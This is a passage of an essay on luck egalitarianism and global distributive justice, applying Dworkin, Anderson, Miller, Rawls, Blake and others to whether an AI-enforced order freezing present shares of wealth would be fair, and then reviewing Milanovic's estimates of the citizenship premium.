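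A third person, Dana, joined the company on the same day as Claire, earned and saved the same amounts, and took the bonus in cash. She has $200,000. Dana had the same choice as Claire, so the $4.95 million difference between them is option luck. Between Claire and Tunde, the same difference looks largely like brute luck. Whether a fortune counts as option luck therefore depends on whom its owner is compared with, not just on how the owner made it. Very few people have had the chance to take part of their pay in shares of a leading AI company.

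It is hard to say how much Tunde lost by not getting the offer. If the shares had a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold and would otherwise become worthless, they were worth $50,000 on average, the same as the bonus. If the chance was 5%, they were worth $250,000. But all the shares of a company rise together, so Tunde would have $5 million today if he had received the same offer and taken the shares, though nobody knows whether he would have taken them.

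A luck egalitarian who cares about prospects would compensate Tunde for the average value. Brian Barry's story of the nurses, which Arneson retells in his postscript, is an argument against considering only prospects. In the story, nurses in a society with deep class divisions have been secretly swapping newborn babies at random. Every baby therefore had the same prospects at birth, but this hardly makes the society just, since the children in poor families never agreed to the lottery. Tunde did not agree to go without the shares either. But paying him as though he had certainly taken them would leave him better off than Dana, who had the choice and turned them down. Some figure in between seems fair, but the distinction between brute and option luck does not determine which.

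Dworkin's definition also raises a problem about foresight, because it covers risks that people should have anticipated. If a well-informed person in Claire's position would have thought a tenfold rise possible and a hundredfold rise absurd, then most of her gain was not part of any gamble she calculated, much like oil found under a house bought for its view.

### Unchosen talent and ambition

Luck egalitarians generally treat talent as brute luck and effort as choice. The case assumes that the two engineers are equally able, so talent gives neither an advantage over the other. But both were lucky compared with a classmate who worked just as hard and failed the entrance exam, since neither chose the abilities they were born with.

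However, effort often depends on talent and circumstances. Suppose Claire saved a quarter of her pay because her parents had taught her about investing, and each engineer would have saved at the other's rate in the other's city. If we credit Claire for what she actually saved, Tunde can reply that he would have done the same in her place. We could instead credit people with their average thrift across all the places where they might have grown up. Tunde and Claire would then come out equal, but two people who saved the same amount could get different rewards because of what they would have done if they had grown up elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a similar case with four people and finds both solutions unattractive. The label "choice" in the table is therefore much less secure than it looks, though this doesn't refute luck egalitarianism.

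The problem leads to a regress if people are responsible only for what they choose and anything caused by luck is itself luck. Claire's thrift then counts as hers only if she also chose whatever made her thrifty. She must also have chosen whatever caused that choice, and so on back to causes before her birth, which she could not have chosen. By this reasoning, nobody is responsible for anything. Arneson accepts a version of this conclusion, namely that if all actions have causes that rule out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare.

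Many philosophers take such a sweeping conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is false. They may be right, but they must then explain why a deprived childhood sometimes does reduce a person's responsibility. One answer is that people are responsible for actions that come from normal deliberation, the kind that responds to reasons, even if earlier events caused it. On this view, Tunde and Claire are both responsible for how much they saved, but the difference between their savings may still be unfair because they were deliberating about very different sums.

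Cohen replies that if political philosophy turns out to depend on the problem of free will, "that is just tough luck" and no reason to abandon the argument. He also thinks it depends on that problem less than people fear, because one doesn't have to decide whether a choice was completely free. Choices are genuine to different degrees, depending for instance on how much the person knew, and the more genuine the choice, the less the person has to complain about. He thinks no part of anyone's situation is entirely the result of choice. This seems the most workable answer, although it replaces a sharp distinction with differences of degree that nobody knows how to measure accurately.

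If the regress argument succeeds, no large share results from responsible choice, so a luck egalitarian has to favor more equality. People who want to keep large shares would need a different kind of defense, such as Nozick's claim that people can be entitled to things they did nothing to deserve.

### Whether removing luck leads to equality

Susan Hurley criticized luck egalitarianism in *Luck and Equality* (2001), an exchange of papers with Arneson. She argued that the aim of neutralizing luck can neither require nor justify an equal distribution. In her view, luck may help determine what is available for redistribution, but not how it should be redistributed.

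Her point is easiest to see with two castaways, one on a fertile island and one on a barren island. The inequality between them is pure luck. A passing egalitarian then gives the castaway on the barren island enough fertilizer to make the two equally well off. Neither castaway had any control over the fertilizer, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was, and the gift has not brought them any closer to a distribution free of luck.

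Luck egalitarians reply that "neutralizing luck" is shorthand for removing the differences that luck makes between people, which the fertilizer does. Cohen added that eliminating luck is part of what egalitarianism is, just as promoting utility is part of what utilitarianism is, and that he never meant it as an argument for the view. Metapsychology's *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, a review of Hurley's later book, objects that she uses "luck" in a special sense that differs from the one in the economist John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity, so some of her criticism may not apply to his theory.

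These replies save the view from incoherence, but they concede that luck egalitarians start from equality and use luck to explain which departures from it are acceptable. Nozick similarly complained that Rawls assumed equality instead of arguing for it. Someone who thinks that Claire owns her shares outright, however lucky she was, will not change his mind on learning that 96% of the gap, or all of it, is due to luck. The third premise of the objection therefore still needs separate support, which impartiality might provide, as in Rawls's original position.

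### Anderson's critique

Anderson, who gave luck egalitarianism its name, thinks it is wrong about why equality matters. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. On the strictest version of the view, which she finds in the work of Eric Rakowski, paramedics who learn that he is uninsured and at fault can leave him by the road without doing him an injustice. On the same version, people who build houses in a flood plain have no claim to disaster relief, since they could have lived elsewhere, and parents, mostly mothers, who give up wages to look after children have chosen their poverty. A prudent woman who has had a run of bad luck may drop her insurance to feed her family, and if disaster follows, her ruin also counts as the result of a gamble.

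She also objects to how the view treats the people it helps. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends out checks with letters explaining that the recipients are untalented, ugly or awkward, and that their betters have agreed to make it up to them. She argues that aid given on these grounds expresses pity rather than respect for the recipients as equals.

Anderson's alternative is *democratic equality*. She argues that the purpose of equality is to end oppression, which people impose on one another, and to create a community whose members relate as equals. In her view, society should guarantee every law-abiding citizen the means to take part in it freely at all times, whatever gambles they have lost.

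Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that Anderson ignores more moderate versions of the view and exaggerates its commitment to unregulated markets. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (1999) likewise denies that luck egalitarians have to accept her description of them. Marc Fleurbaey, a moderate, would help a motorcyclist who crashed without a helmet, because he thinks justice also forbids leaving anyone very badly off. Arneson can argue that foresight and willpower are partly luck, so even the reckless have some claim to protection. Anderson calls this argument insulting because it implies that citizens are too foolish to run their own lives. A guaranteed minimum avoids the insult, but luck egalitarians who adopt one have accepted part of her position.

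Anderson's letters are most damaging to a policy that compensates people for personal defects. In a letter to Tunde, he would read that he is as good an engineer as Claire and that employers paid him a sixth as much because of where he was born. It is hard to find anything humiliating in that. Anderson calls it "obviously correct" that nobody deserves their parents or birthplace, and her argument does not support keeping a lucky fortune for its own sake.

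One weakness of her view is that once everyone has enough to function as an equal citizen, she has no direct objection to whatever inequality remains, even if an available alternative would benefit the poorer citizens and not the richer ones. Raising the guaranteed level would help, but others would then have to keep paying for people who are repeatedly careless. This weakness may be less serious for shares of influence than for income, because very unequal power can be a wrong in itself, and people who control most of what happens in a society do not obviously relate to the rest as equals.

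### Correcting a baseline without equalizing it

Luck egalitarianism therefore doesn't condemn every unequal baseline. Dana has much less than Claire, but she had the same choice and took the cash, and on Dworkin's view it would be unfair to tax Claire for Dana's benefit. Other luck egalitarians disagree. Peter Vallentyne thinks justice permits the state to tax winning gambles and compensate losing ones, provided that people know the rules before they bet. A government could announce such a tax on future gains from AI shares, but could not impose it on Claire after she had made her choice. Shlomi Segall and others hold that differences due to option luck are as unjust as any other, because a gambler isn't responsible for how the dice fall. This view doesn't commit them to taxing the winners, since other values may count against it.

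The size of the correction between Claire and Tunde depends almost entirely on how one classifies a gamble that only Claire could take. If the rise in the shares counts as option luck, only the $150,000 from pay and the bonus offer should be divided equally. Tunde would then have $95,000 and Claire $5.075 million, about 53 times as much. If the rise counts as brute luck because Tunde never had the chance to take the gamble, the two should share everything equally except the $30,000 from Claire's extra thrift. Tunde would then have $2.57 million and Claire $2.6 million, about 1% more.

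There are two reasons to favor the larger correction when a lasting share of influence is at stake. One is how little the gamblers knew about what they were betting. When Dana took the bonus, she thought she was giving up a chance of being rich. If AI systems later fix everyone's share of influence at what they own on a certain date, she has also given up influence over the long-run future, and nobody told her that was part of the bet. By Cohen's standard, the less she knew about the stakes, the more reason she has to complain.

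The other is that option luck belongs to the person who took the gamble, and Claire's daughter took none. If she inherits the shares, she is as lucky in her parents as any heir to a landed estate, and Tunde's son is as unlucky as if Claire had never risked anything. Luck egalitarians who could accept a distribution among the people who made the bets may therefore reject the same distribution among their children.

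The calculation also assumes that Tunde's claim on Claire is as strong as Dana's would have been if the company had refused to offer her the shares. Cohen's and Arneson's tests contain no exception for national borders, but many philosophers think people owe equality only to those who live under the same institutions.

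## Whether nationality is arbitrary in the same way as class or race

Tunde, the engineer from Lagos, earns a sixth of what Claire earns for the same work. If employers paid him less because of his race, or because his father was a porter, almost everyone would call it unjust. They pay him less because he was born in Nigeria and works there, and many of the same people accept this. Some philosophers think it is wrong to accept it, since nobody chooses a nationality any more than a race or a class of birth. Their opponents mostly agree that nobody chooses these things, but deny that this settles what people in different countries owe one another.

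### Citizenship as an inherited privilege

In "Aliens and Citizens" (1987), the political theorist Joseph Carens called citizenship in a rich democracy "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege". Like a title of nobility, it comes at birth, greatly improves a person's prospects and is hard for outsiders to get. Armed guards enforce it against poor foreigners who try to cross the border for work. Carens concluded that borders should generally be open.

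Open borders would help Tunde a lot today, because he could move to San Francisco and earn what Claire earns. They would help him much less if AI did most of the work, because he would arrive with only the property he already had.

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar compares citizenship to inherited property in *The Birthright Lottery* (2009). Most people get their citizenship from their birthplace or their parents, as their children do. Shachar likens this to entail, an old English arrangement that kept an estate in one family by preventing each heir from selling it or leaving it to anyone else. Entailed estates have largely disappeared, but states still pass on membership, with the security and opportunity it brings, in much the same way. She would keep borders and ask citizens of rich countries to pay a levy on their inherited citizenship, to improve the opportunities of children born in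 poor countries. A levy could still do some good in a world without wages, because it can transfer property.

Other philosophers started from Rawls, who held that class of birth should not settle people's prospects but applied this only within a single society. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that this limit makes no sense once trade and investment join countries in a worldwide scheme of cooperation. If principles of justice govern such schemes, people behind the veil of ignorance must not know their nationality either, and they would choose the difference principle for the whole world. Thomas Pogge argued in *Realizing Rawls* (1989) that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender and class. On his view, global institutions are just only if the inequalities they produce tend to make the worst position in the world as good as it can feasibly be.

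Brian Barry objected that trade alone does not create a common enterprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes his example of the Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe, who exchanged goods with other peoples without forming a single cooperative scheme with them. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, answers by drawing on Rawls's reply to Nozick. Exchanges are fair only against a fair background, and a long series of individually fair exchanges can destroy that background without anyone intending it. People who trade on a large scale therefore need institutions to keep the background fair. If the world lacks such institutions, their absence is a reason to build them rather than to conclude that justice stops at the border.

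Simon Caney imagines two societies, one prosperous and one very poor, that know about each other but have no contact, so his argument doesn't rely on trade. One person from each society has the same abilities and needs and works equally hard, yet the person in the prosperous society has far more. Caney sees no basis for her having more except the luck of living there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Caney's view with the lost island of Atlantis. Suppose the rest of the world has become perfectly just when Atlantis rises from the sea, and every Atlantean has a few diamonds that make them richer than the average person elsewhere. Caney's view seems to imply that the Atlanteans must share the diamonds simply because other people have less. Many find this hard to believe, partly because the Atlanteans aren't keeping anyone from anything except their own diamonds. The case therefore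 has little bearing on rules that would reserve resources nobody has reached yet.

Anyone who wants equality across borders must also say what people should have equal amounts of. Darrel Moellendorf's ideal is that a child in rural Mozambique should be as likely as the child of a Swiss bank executive to reach that executive's position. Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, points out that the Mozambican child would first have to learn German, French or Italian, so the ideal makes more sense if it means an equal chance of an equally good position somewhere. That requires a way to compare positions and opportunities. A village with only a football pitch is as well off for sport as one with only a tennis court, but few people would say that a school makes up for the lack of a church, or the reverse. Shared understandings settle such questions within a country, but Miller thinks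 the world as a whole has too few of them. Shares of influence are easier to compare because they are fractions of one total.

### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Miller's main complaint is about the word "arbitrary". He thinks the usual argument runs like this.

1. People are not responsible for their nationality.
2. If two people differ only in features they are not responsible for, it is wrong to treat them differently.
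3. So it is wrong to treat people differently because of their nationality.

He accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2. Someone disabled from birth isn't responsible for having greater needs, yet nearly everyone thinks she should get extra resources. The argument looks sound only because "morally arbitrary" can mean either "unchosen" or "irrelevant to how we should treat people", and the first meaning does not imply the second. Nozick found a similar gap in the argument from undeserved talents.

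Luck egalitarians can reply, as the philosopher Nils Holtug did, that extra help keeps a disabled person from being worse off through bad luck, so the example doesn't count against them. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller concedes this and offers another example. If a script calls for a blue-eyed character, eye colour is relevant to who gets the part, although no actor chose it. A luck egalitarian may still object to the blue-eyed actor's good fortune, but that objection depends on luck egalitarianism, and calling eye colour arbitrary adds nothing for anyone who doesn't already hold that view.

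Miller is right about this, but defenders of national advantages still have to show why nationality is relevant. Someone who thought race relevant to wages could make the same point, and we would ask him for a reason. There are better reasons for treating nationality as relevant, at least for some purposes. It is relevant to who votes in a Nigerian election, because the winners will govern Nigerians, and to who draws a pension that Nigerian workers have paid for. Its relevance to shares in a distant galaxy is much harder to see, since no nation has built, governed or visited that galaxy. The best answer may be that some nations can afford to go there because they saved and invested more than others.

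### National choices and the people born afterwards

Rawls gives a version of that answer in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines a second original position, in which the parties represent peoples instead of individuals. They don't know how large or rich their people is, but they know it has enough to be *well-ordered*, which roughly means that it can maintain decent political institutions. They agree to keep treaties, respect human rights and help peoples too badly off to become well-ordered, but not to anything like the difference principle. The duty to help ends once every people is well-ordered, however unequal they still are, and it may call for advice and institution-building more than money.

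His argument for stopping there has roughly this form.

1. A people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, its institutions and its choices about saving, education and population.
2. A well-ordered people is responsible for those choices.
3. Making one well-ordered people compensate another for the results would fail to respect their choices.
4. So once every people is well-ordered, justice does not require richer peoples to keep paying poorer ones.

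Rawls illustrates this with two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One industrializes and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. Rawls finds it unacceptable to tax the industrial country for the pastoral one's benefit, especially since a principle of global equality would continue the payments for as long as any gap remained.

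This argument is persuasive about the adults who chose the pastoral life, but not about a child born there in the thirty-fifth year, who chose nothing and begins life in a country half as rich as its neighbour. Her parents' decision is brute luck for her, as Claire's gamble is for Claire's daughter. Some of the adults may not have chosen either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Rawls counts some undemocratic societies as well-ordered, so people could become poor through policies they had no part in making.

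Miller answers the objection about children by comparing families with countries. A state could in principle tax all inheritances at 100% and give every 18-year-old the same sum. Parents could then live as they liked without affecting their children's starting point. Nobody can do the same for countries, because their members don't all start at the same time. If the world reset national wealth every 30 years, people who came of age in the tenth year would be better or worse off because of decisions made since the last reset. To prevent this, a central authority would have to take almost every important decision away from the nations.

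That is a good argument against exact equality, but the child still isn't responsible for her country's choices, and a smaller correction would leave plenty of room for self-government. Suppose the industrial country has 200 units per person and the pastoral one has 100, with equal populations. A transfer of 10 units per person would leave them with 190 and 110. The pastoral country would still have much less because of its choice, but its children would start somewhat less far behind.

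Premise 1 is also open to dispute. Pogge argues that international rules keep some countries poor. They let any group that seizes control of a territory sell its resources and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. His critics doubt that anyone can show how much poverty these rules cause. Rawls was not defending the world as it is, since many countries are not well-ordered.

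The two-country example supports fixing shares even less. If the pastoral country's grandchildren decide to industrialize, they can catch up. But if AI systems held shares constant from the thirty-fifth year, the grandchildren would keep one-third of the two countries' combined wealth however much they saved. Rawls and Miller both defend inequality between countries as the result of letting peoples decide for themselves. Fixed shares, however, would preserve the results of past decisions while removing much of the effect of later ones.

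### Equality only among people who share institutions

On the *relational view*, people owe each other duties of equality only if they share certain institutions, such as a coercive state. This would explain why nationality differs from class, even though nobody chooses either. A lord and a serf live under the same law, which makes one rich and the other poor, but no common government gives a citizen of a rich country more than a citizen of a poor one. Defenders of the view disagree about which institutions matter and why.

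In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) bases his answer on coercion. Abizadeh sets out the reasoning in formal premises, which are roughly as follows.

1. Coercion interferes with people's control over their own lives, so a state must justify its ongoing coercion to everyone it coerces.
2. To justify it, the state must care how well off those people are compared with one another, and not just whether they have enough.
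3. States do not coerce foreigners in this way.
4. So a state need not care how well off foreigners are compared with its own citizens.

Abizadeh grants the first two premises but disputes the third. States regularly use force to keep foreigners out, and people sell everything they own and risk their lives to get past the guards. Blake replies that this is a different kind of coercion, which needs a different justification. Domestic law settles what people own, which contracts bind them and who pays for damage, whereas a border only keeps people out. Abizadeh answers that keeping people out also determines who may work and trade where. He adds that Blake's conclusion follows only if coercion is the only possible source of duties of equality, and premises 1 and 2 show at most that it is one source.

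Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argues that coercion alone doesn't entitle people to ask why they should accept arbitrary inequalities. As Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) explains, he thinks citizens can ask this because they must obey the law and are also partly responsible for it, since the state makes it in their name. Immigration officers who turn Tunde away don't ask him to accept the law or claim to act for him. In Nagel's view, they must respect his basic human rights, but they needn't show that the law gives equal weight to his interests. Nagel also accepts a humanitarian duty to relieve desperate poverty anywhere.

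The lecturer who wrote the Pomona notes could not see what shared responsibility for the rules has to do with reducing arbitrary inequality. Others in the class wondered whether Nagel's argument weakens the case for equality under a dictatorship, where people have less responsibility for the law. Abizadeh makes a similar point and calls the result perverse, because a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by ruling through force alone and dropping any claim to act for his subjects. Nagel denies that colonial rulers escape in this way, since they expected their subjects to uphold the laws and, he says, meant to serve the subjects' interests. But a tyrant who rules through force alone would still escape, unless every kind of rule counts as rule in the subjects' name.

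Andrea Sangiovanni (2007) bases equality on reciprocity rather than coercion. People who support a state, for instance by paying taxes and obeying its laws, give one another physical security and a stable system of property. Nobody can get rich without these, so people owe a fair return to the others who help maintain them. On this view, Claire owes much of her success to other Americans but little of it to Nigerians. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, assumes that the moral claim about what people owe one another is right, but disputes the empirical claim that only people within a state have such relations.

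### What common rules make of birthplace

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan agrees that institutions matter but thinks the relational view requires too much of them. Tan (2011), in *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, argues that being born south of the Rio Grande is not in itself unjust. In a world without states, a person born there could walk north. Rules about immigration, territory, natural resources, patents and trade make that birthplace a serious disadvantage. Tan argues that people who impose common rules on one another must not let those rules turn unchosen facts into advantages for some and disadvantages for others. This applies even if the rules are not democratic and nobody makes them in anyone's name.

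Tan's version gives Miller the kind of principle he asked for, one that links "unchosen" to "irrelevant", but only where common rules exist. It also covers the child in the pastoral country. Rules about territory and citizenship confine her to the country whose voters made the choice, so she can object to those rules without denying that the voters were free to choose. Miller would still reject this version because he rejects luck egalitarianism in any form, but it is more modest than Caney's and avoids the problem with Atlantis.

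Critics say that if people discovered a thriving but poorer society on a less fertile planet, luck egalitarians would absurdly have to share Earth's wealth with it. Tan agrees that this would be absurd but denies that his luck egalitarianism implies it, because no common rules made the aliens poorer. If galactic rules forbade the aliens to use Earth's resources without permission, or to redirect the Sun's energy, he thinks they would have a claim to a larger share, because the rules would be part of the reason they were poor. An order that extended today's property rights to other galaxies would be much like this second case, with people from poor countries in the aliens' place.

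### Whether a worldwide AI order would be a shared institution

These philosophers were writing about states, so applying their views to share-preserving AI is an inference. The order could take two forms. In one, a single system records who owns what and enforces the record worldwide, and nobody can opt out. In the other, each country's AI systems enforce that country's law, and treaties oblige them to respect property in other countries.

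| View | What gives rise to duties of equality | Single worldwide system | National systems linked by treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | Coercive law that settles who owns what | Present worldwide | Present within each country |
| Nagel | Coercion in the name of the people subject to it | Present worldwide if the system claims to act for everyone | Present within each country whose state acts in its people's name |
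| Sangiovanni | Helping one another maintain security and property | Present worldwide if obeying the rules counts as helping | Present within each country on the same condition |
| Tan | Common rules that turn birthplace into advantage | Present worldwide | Present worldwide |

The single system seems to meet Blake's condition. Machines would stop Tunde if he tried to use resources that the record assigned to Claire, and the same rules would determine what else each of them could own. Their property would no longer depend on separate Nigerian and American laws, so premise 3 of Blake's argument would be false for everyone on Earth.

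It is less certain that Nagel's condition applies. If the system's designers say it serves all of humanity and ask people everywhere to accept it, they are acting in Tunde's name and owe him an explanation of his small share. If they impose it without asking, the condition does not seem to apply, and the designers would owe Tunde less because they had treated him worse. Abizadeh's tyrant shows why that is hard to accept. Nagel expects effective but illegitimate global power to come before global justice, because people need an institution to make demands of before they can make it fair. An AI order might be such an institution, but only if people could still change it.

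If AI systems do the policing, run the courts and produce the goods, people may contribute nothing except obedience. Nationality would then stop making a difference on Sangiovanni's view, whether or not obedience counts as helping. If it counts, Tunde contributes as much as Claire, and reciprocity extends to the whole world. If it doesn't, neither of them contributes, and Claire no longer owes other Americans equality on this ground either.

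The treaty version is harder to judge. Someone who holds the relational view could say that it only keeps countries from interfering with one another, as international law tries to do now. Valentini (2009) gives a reason to doubt this by distinguishing coercion by an agent from coercion by a system of rules that enough agents support. If every country's machines enforce the same division of wealth, a person with almost nothing cannot escape it by moving, even though no single authority is in charge. Blake and Nagel would probably answer that countries remain free to change their own laws and leave their treaties. That answer works only if countries really could leave, which is less likely the more reliably the treaties preserve shares.

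Even if the relational view applies, it might require an equal division only of what the new institution produces, and leave earlier wealth alone. Sangiovanni limits global duties in this way, to the public goods a global system provides. But if total wealth grew a thousandfold after the baseline, 99.9% of it would be new, and the common system of property would have helped to produce it. Letting people keep their baseline wealth is therefore very different from giving them the same fraction of all later wealth.

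*On the surprising implications of coercion theory* argues that if coercion is not fully justified by being necessary for people's autonomy, an equal distribution of goods cannot make up for it, although political equality might. On this argument, people living under an AI order could more readily demand an equal say in its rules than an equal income. This would not help someone who wants to preserve present shares of influence, because influence partly consists of having a say in the rules.

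The relational view is thus a much better defence of today's inequality between countries than of a worldwide system that preserves it. Caney rejects the relational view in both cases. In *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, his reply to a later book of Blake's, he holds that vastly unequal opportunities are unjust wherever people live, whether or not a state coerces them. On his view, an AI order would continue an injustice that already exists.

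### Favouring compatriots

Claire may still owe more to other Americans than to Tunde. Miller defends such duties with the example of a missing child. A child's disappearance is equally bad whoever the parents are, but a mother has far more reason to search for her own child than for a stranger's, and people in her village have more reason to join the search than people elsewhere. He thinks belonging to a nation can also create special duties, because compatriots share an identity, make decisions together and insure one another against illness and unemployment.

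Even if he is right, this concerns how people should use the resources they have a right to, and doesn't settle how much they have a right to. The mother may spend all her time on her own child, but she may not stop the police from looking for the other one, and Miller says she must tell them anything she knows that could help. Medieval nobles had real duties to their relatives too, but few people think those duties justified the size of their estates. A rule that fixes foreigners' shares forever needs a justification that foreigners could accept, and people's duties to their compatriots don't provide one.

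Miller thinks global justice requires respect for basic human rights, an end to exploitation, and a chance for every community to govern itself and pursue justice at home. His main worry about inequality is that rich countries will use their wealth to dominate poor ones. Fixed shares could violate the requirement of self-government by leaving poor countries too little influence to pursue their own aims. If every country had plenty of room to pursue its aims and nobody interfered, fixed shares need not violate that requirement, and Miller would see nothing wrong with the remaining inequality as such.

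The amount that counts as enough can change, however. Holtug imagines a society that discovers vitamins that extend life to 400 years and refuses to share them, although it easily could. Miller replies that the discovery would change everyone's idea of a normal human life, and with it the minimum that people can demand. AI could bring changes at least as large, so a share that looked ample at the baseline might later fall below the minimum. Miller's theory would then require the shares to change.

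## How large the citizenship premium is

The philosophers who disagree about whether Tunde has a complaint mostly assume that being born in Nigeria puts him at a large disadvantage. Economists have tried to measure that disadvantage. The *citizenship premium* is the extra income associated with living in one country rather than a poorer one, at the same rank in the national income distribution. An example is the difference in income between a person at the middle of the American distribution and a person at the middle of the Nigerian one.

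The objection to preserving present shares of influence holds only if the citizenship premium is large, birthplace causes it, and it affects people's influence as well as their income. It is harder to show that birthplace is the cause than that the premium is large.

### What a person's country predicts

The best-known estimates come from the economist Branko Milanovic's *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015). He used household surveys from 118 countries, which together represent 94% of the world's population. Most of the surveys were from within a year of 2008. He ranked the people in each country by household income per head and divided them into 100 groups of equal size. He then expressed each group's average income in dollars adjusted to buy about the same amount in every country.

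The poorest 1% of Germans had about $2,200 a year each on average, and only about 40% of Chinese people had more than that. The richest 1% of Indians had an average of about $7,000, compared with about $180,000 for the richest 1% of Americans.

Milanovic then asked how well one could predict a group's income from two facts about its country. His equation was

ln(y) = b₀ + b₁ ln(m) + b₂ G + e,

where y is the group's income, m is the country's GDP per head (the value of what it produces in a year, divided by its population), G is its Gini coefficient in percentage points, and e is whatever the equation fails to predict. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the step from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as the step from $10,000 to $20,000. He found that 1% more GDP per head goes with about 0.87% more income. One more Gini point goes with 1.5% less, because higher inequality lowers more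 people's incomes than it raises.

The usual measure of how well such an equation fits is R-squared, the fraction of the variation in (log) income that it accounts for. Milanovic calculated it both with every country counted equally, which suits someone who wonders how she would have fared elsewhere, and with countries weighted by population, which describes the world as it is.

| Information about the country | R-squared, countries equal | R-squared, weighted by population |
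|---|---|---|
| GDP per head and Gini coefficient | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Average years of schooling and Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Only which country it is | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The last row does best because a country's name stands in for everything that its residents have in common, including things nobody has measured.

Knowing a person's rank within their country makes their income even easier to predict. Milanovic divided each country's population into twentieths by income and compared the same twentieth across countries, such as the third-poorest. Countries' GDP per head and Gini coefficients then accounted for about 90% of the variation in income. Country is a weaker guide when all the twentieths are compared together, because the incomes of rich people in poor countries overlap with those of poor people in rich ones.

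A country's inequality matters mainly to its poorest and richest people. One more Gini point hurts the poorest twentieth as much as a 7.5% fall in GDP per head, and benefits the richest twentieth about as much as a 3.2% rise. It makes almost no difference to people somewhat above the middle, so their incomes depend almost entirely on how rich the country is.

### 355% or 93 times

In the version that used only the country, Milanovic measured every premium against the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in his data. According to the article, living in the United States instead of Congo raises income by 355%, which would make it 4.55 times as high. But in *Global Inequality*, which uses the same surveys, Milanovic (2016) puts the American premium at 9,200%, or 93 times as much income.

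The article's own figures show that the book is right. The regression has a constant of 5.22, which is the average logarithm of income across Congo's groups. Since e to the power 5.22 is about 185, a typical Congolese income was about $185 a year. Ninety-three times that is roughly $17,000, a believable income for a typical American in 2008. But 4.55 times $185 is only about $840, while even the poorest 1% of Americans in the same data had about $2,500.

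The error seems to come from converting logarithms into percentages. If the American and Congolese averages differ by 4.55 in logarithms, incomes differ by a factor of e to the power 4.55, or about 95. Mistaking 4.55 for the factor itself and subtracting 1 to get the gain would give 355%. The same explanation fits the other countries and the premiums at particular ranks that Milanovic gave in a 2015 column for VoxEU.

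| Compared with Congo | Premium in the article or column | Implied difference in logarithms | Corrected multiple | Multiple in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 355% | 4.55 | 94.6 | 93 |
| Sweden | 329% | 4.29 | 73.0 | 72 |
| Brazil | 164% | 2.64 | 14.0 | 14 |
| Yemen | 32% | 1.32 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Sweden, poorest tenth | 367% | 4.67 | 106.7 | 105 |
| Sweden, 90th percentile | 286% | 3.86 | 47.5 | 47 |
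| Brazil, poorest tenth | 133% | 2.33 | 10.3 | 10 |
| Brazil, 90th percentile | 188% | 2.88 | 17.8 | 18 |

The remaining differences are small and probably come from rounding. The mistake doesn't affect the R-squared figures, so the claim that country accounts for about two-thirds of the variation stands.

The multiple of 93 is so large partly because Congo is an extreme case. An income of $185 a year, or about 50 cents a day, is below the $200 to $300 a year that Milanovic describes as roughly the subsistence minimum, so the Congolese survey may well have missed some of what people lived on. Comparisons between other countries don't depend on that survey. An American had between six and seven times as much as a Brazilian at the same rank, and about 25 times as much as a Yemeni, if we divide the corrected multiple for the United States by the one for each country.

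The premium also varies with a person's place in the income distribution. Living in Sweden is worth most, in proportion, to the poor because incomes there are fairly equal. Brazil is very unequal, so living there is worth most to people near the top.

### Why prediction is not enough

In the book, Milanovic writes that a person would multiply her income by 93 just by being born in the United States instead of Congo. A regression cannot establish this, because it shows only that a person's country predicts their income fairly well. Country would predict income just as well if Americans were rich because they were better trained or worked harder, and a Congolese worker who moved to the United States would then gain much less than the premium.

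Milanovic's defence is that a country's GDP per head is outside any individual's control. That is true, but GDP per head results from what everyone in the country does, so it could still reflect differences in skill or effort between populations.

He has a better answer about effort. People in poor countries work at least as many hours as people in rich ones, and pay for the same occupation differs greatly between countries. He compared hourly wages in New York and London with those in Beijing, Lagos and Delhi, using a 2009 survey by the bank UBS and adjusting for prices. Construction workers in the rich cities earned 11 times as much, skilled industrial workers 6 times and engineers 3 times. It therefore seems unlikely that people in rich countries are rich because they work more, though the wage gaps could partly reflect differences in training or equipment between people with the same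 job title.

Milanovic also uses the average income of each percentile in a country. This matters little for most percentiles, because the people within each one have nearly identical incomes, but incomes in the top percentile vary a lot. That would be a minor defect in a study of poverty, but any study of influence has to measure the very rich accurately because they own so much of the world's wealth.

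The surveys record where people live, which may differ from where they were born or hold citizenship. Residence is a reasonable approximation for the world as a whole, since about 97% of people live in the country where they were born. It works less well in the Gulf states, where many residents are foreign workers with few of the advantages of citizenship.

Milanovic describes his result as a lower bound on global inequality of opportunity because he left out sex, race and parents, which also affect income. It is a lower bound only if everything that varies with country is a *circumstance*, something that affects a person's income but is outside their control. Testing whether country itself causes the income differences requires another kind of evidence.

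### The same worker on two sides of a border

The *place premium* is the wage gain a worker would get by working in a richer country. Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) estimated it in *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, using the wages of about two million people around 2000. For each of 42 developing countries, they compared people born there who worked in the United States with people who had stayed.

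Their main results are for men aged 35 to 39 who had 9 to 12 years of schooling, all in their home country. Nigerians in the United States earned 16.3 times as much as similar men in Nigeria, after adjusting for prices. The ratio was 7.9 for Indians, 2.6 for Mexicans and 4.5 for the median country.

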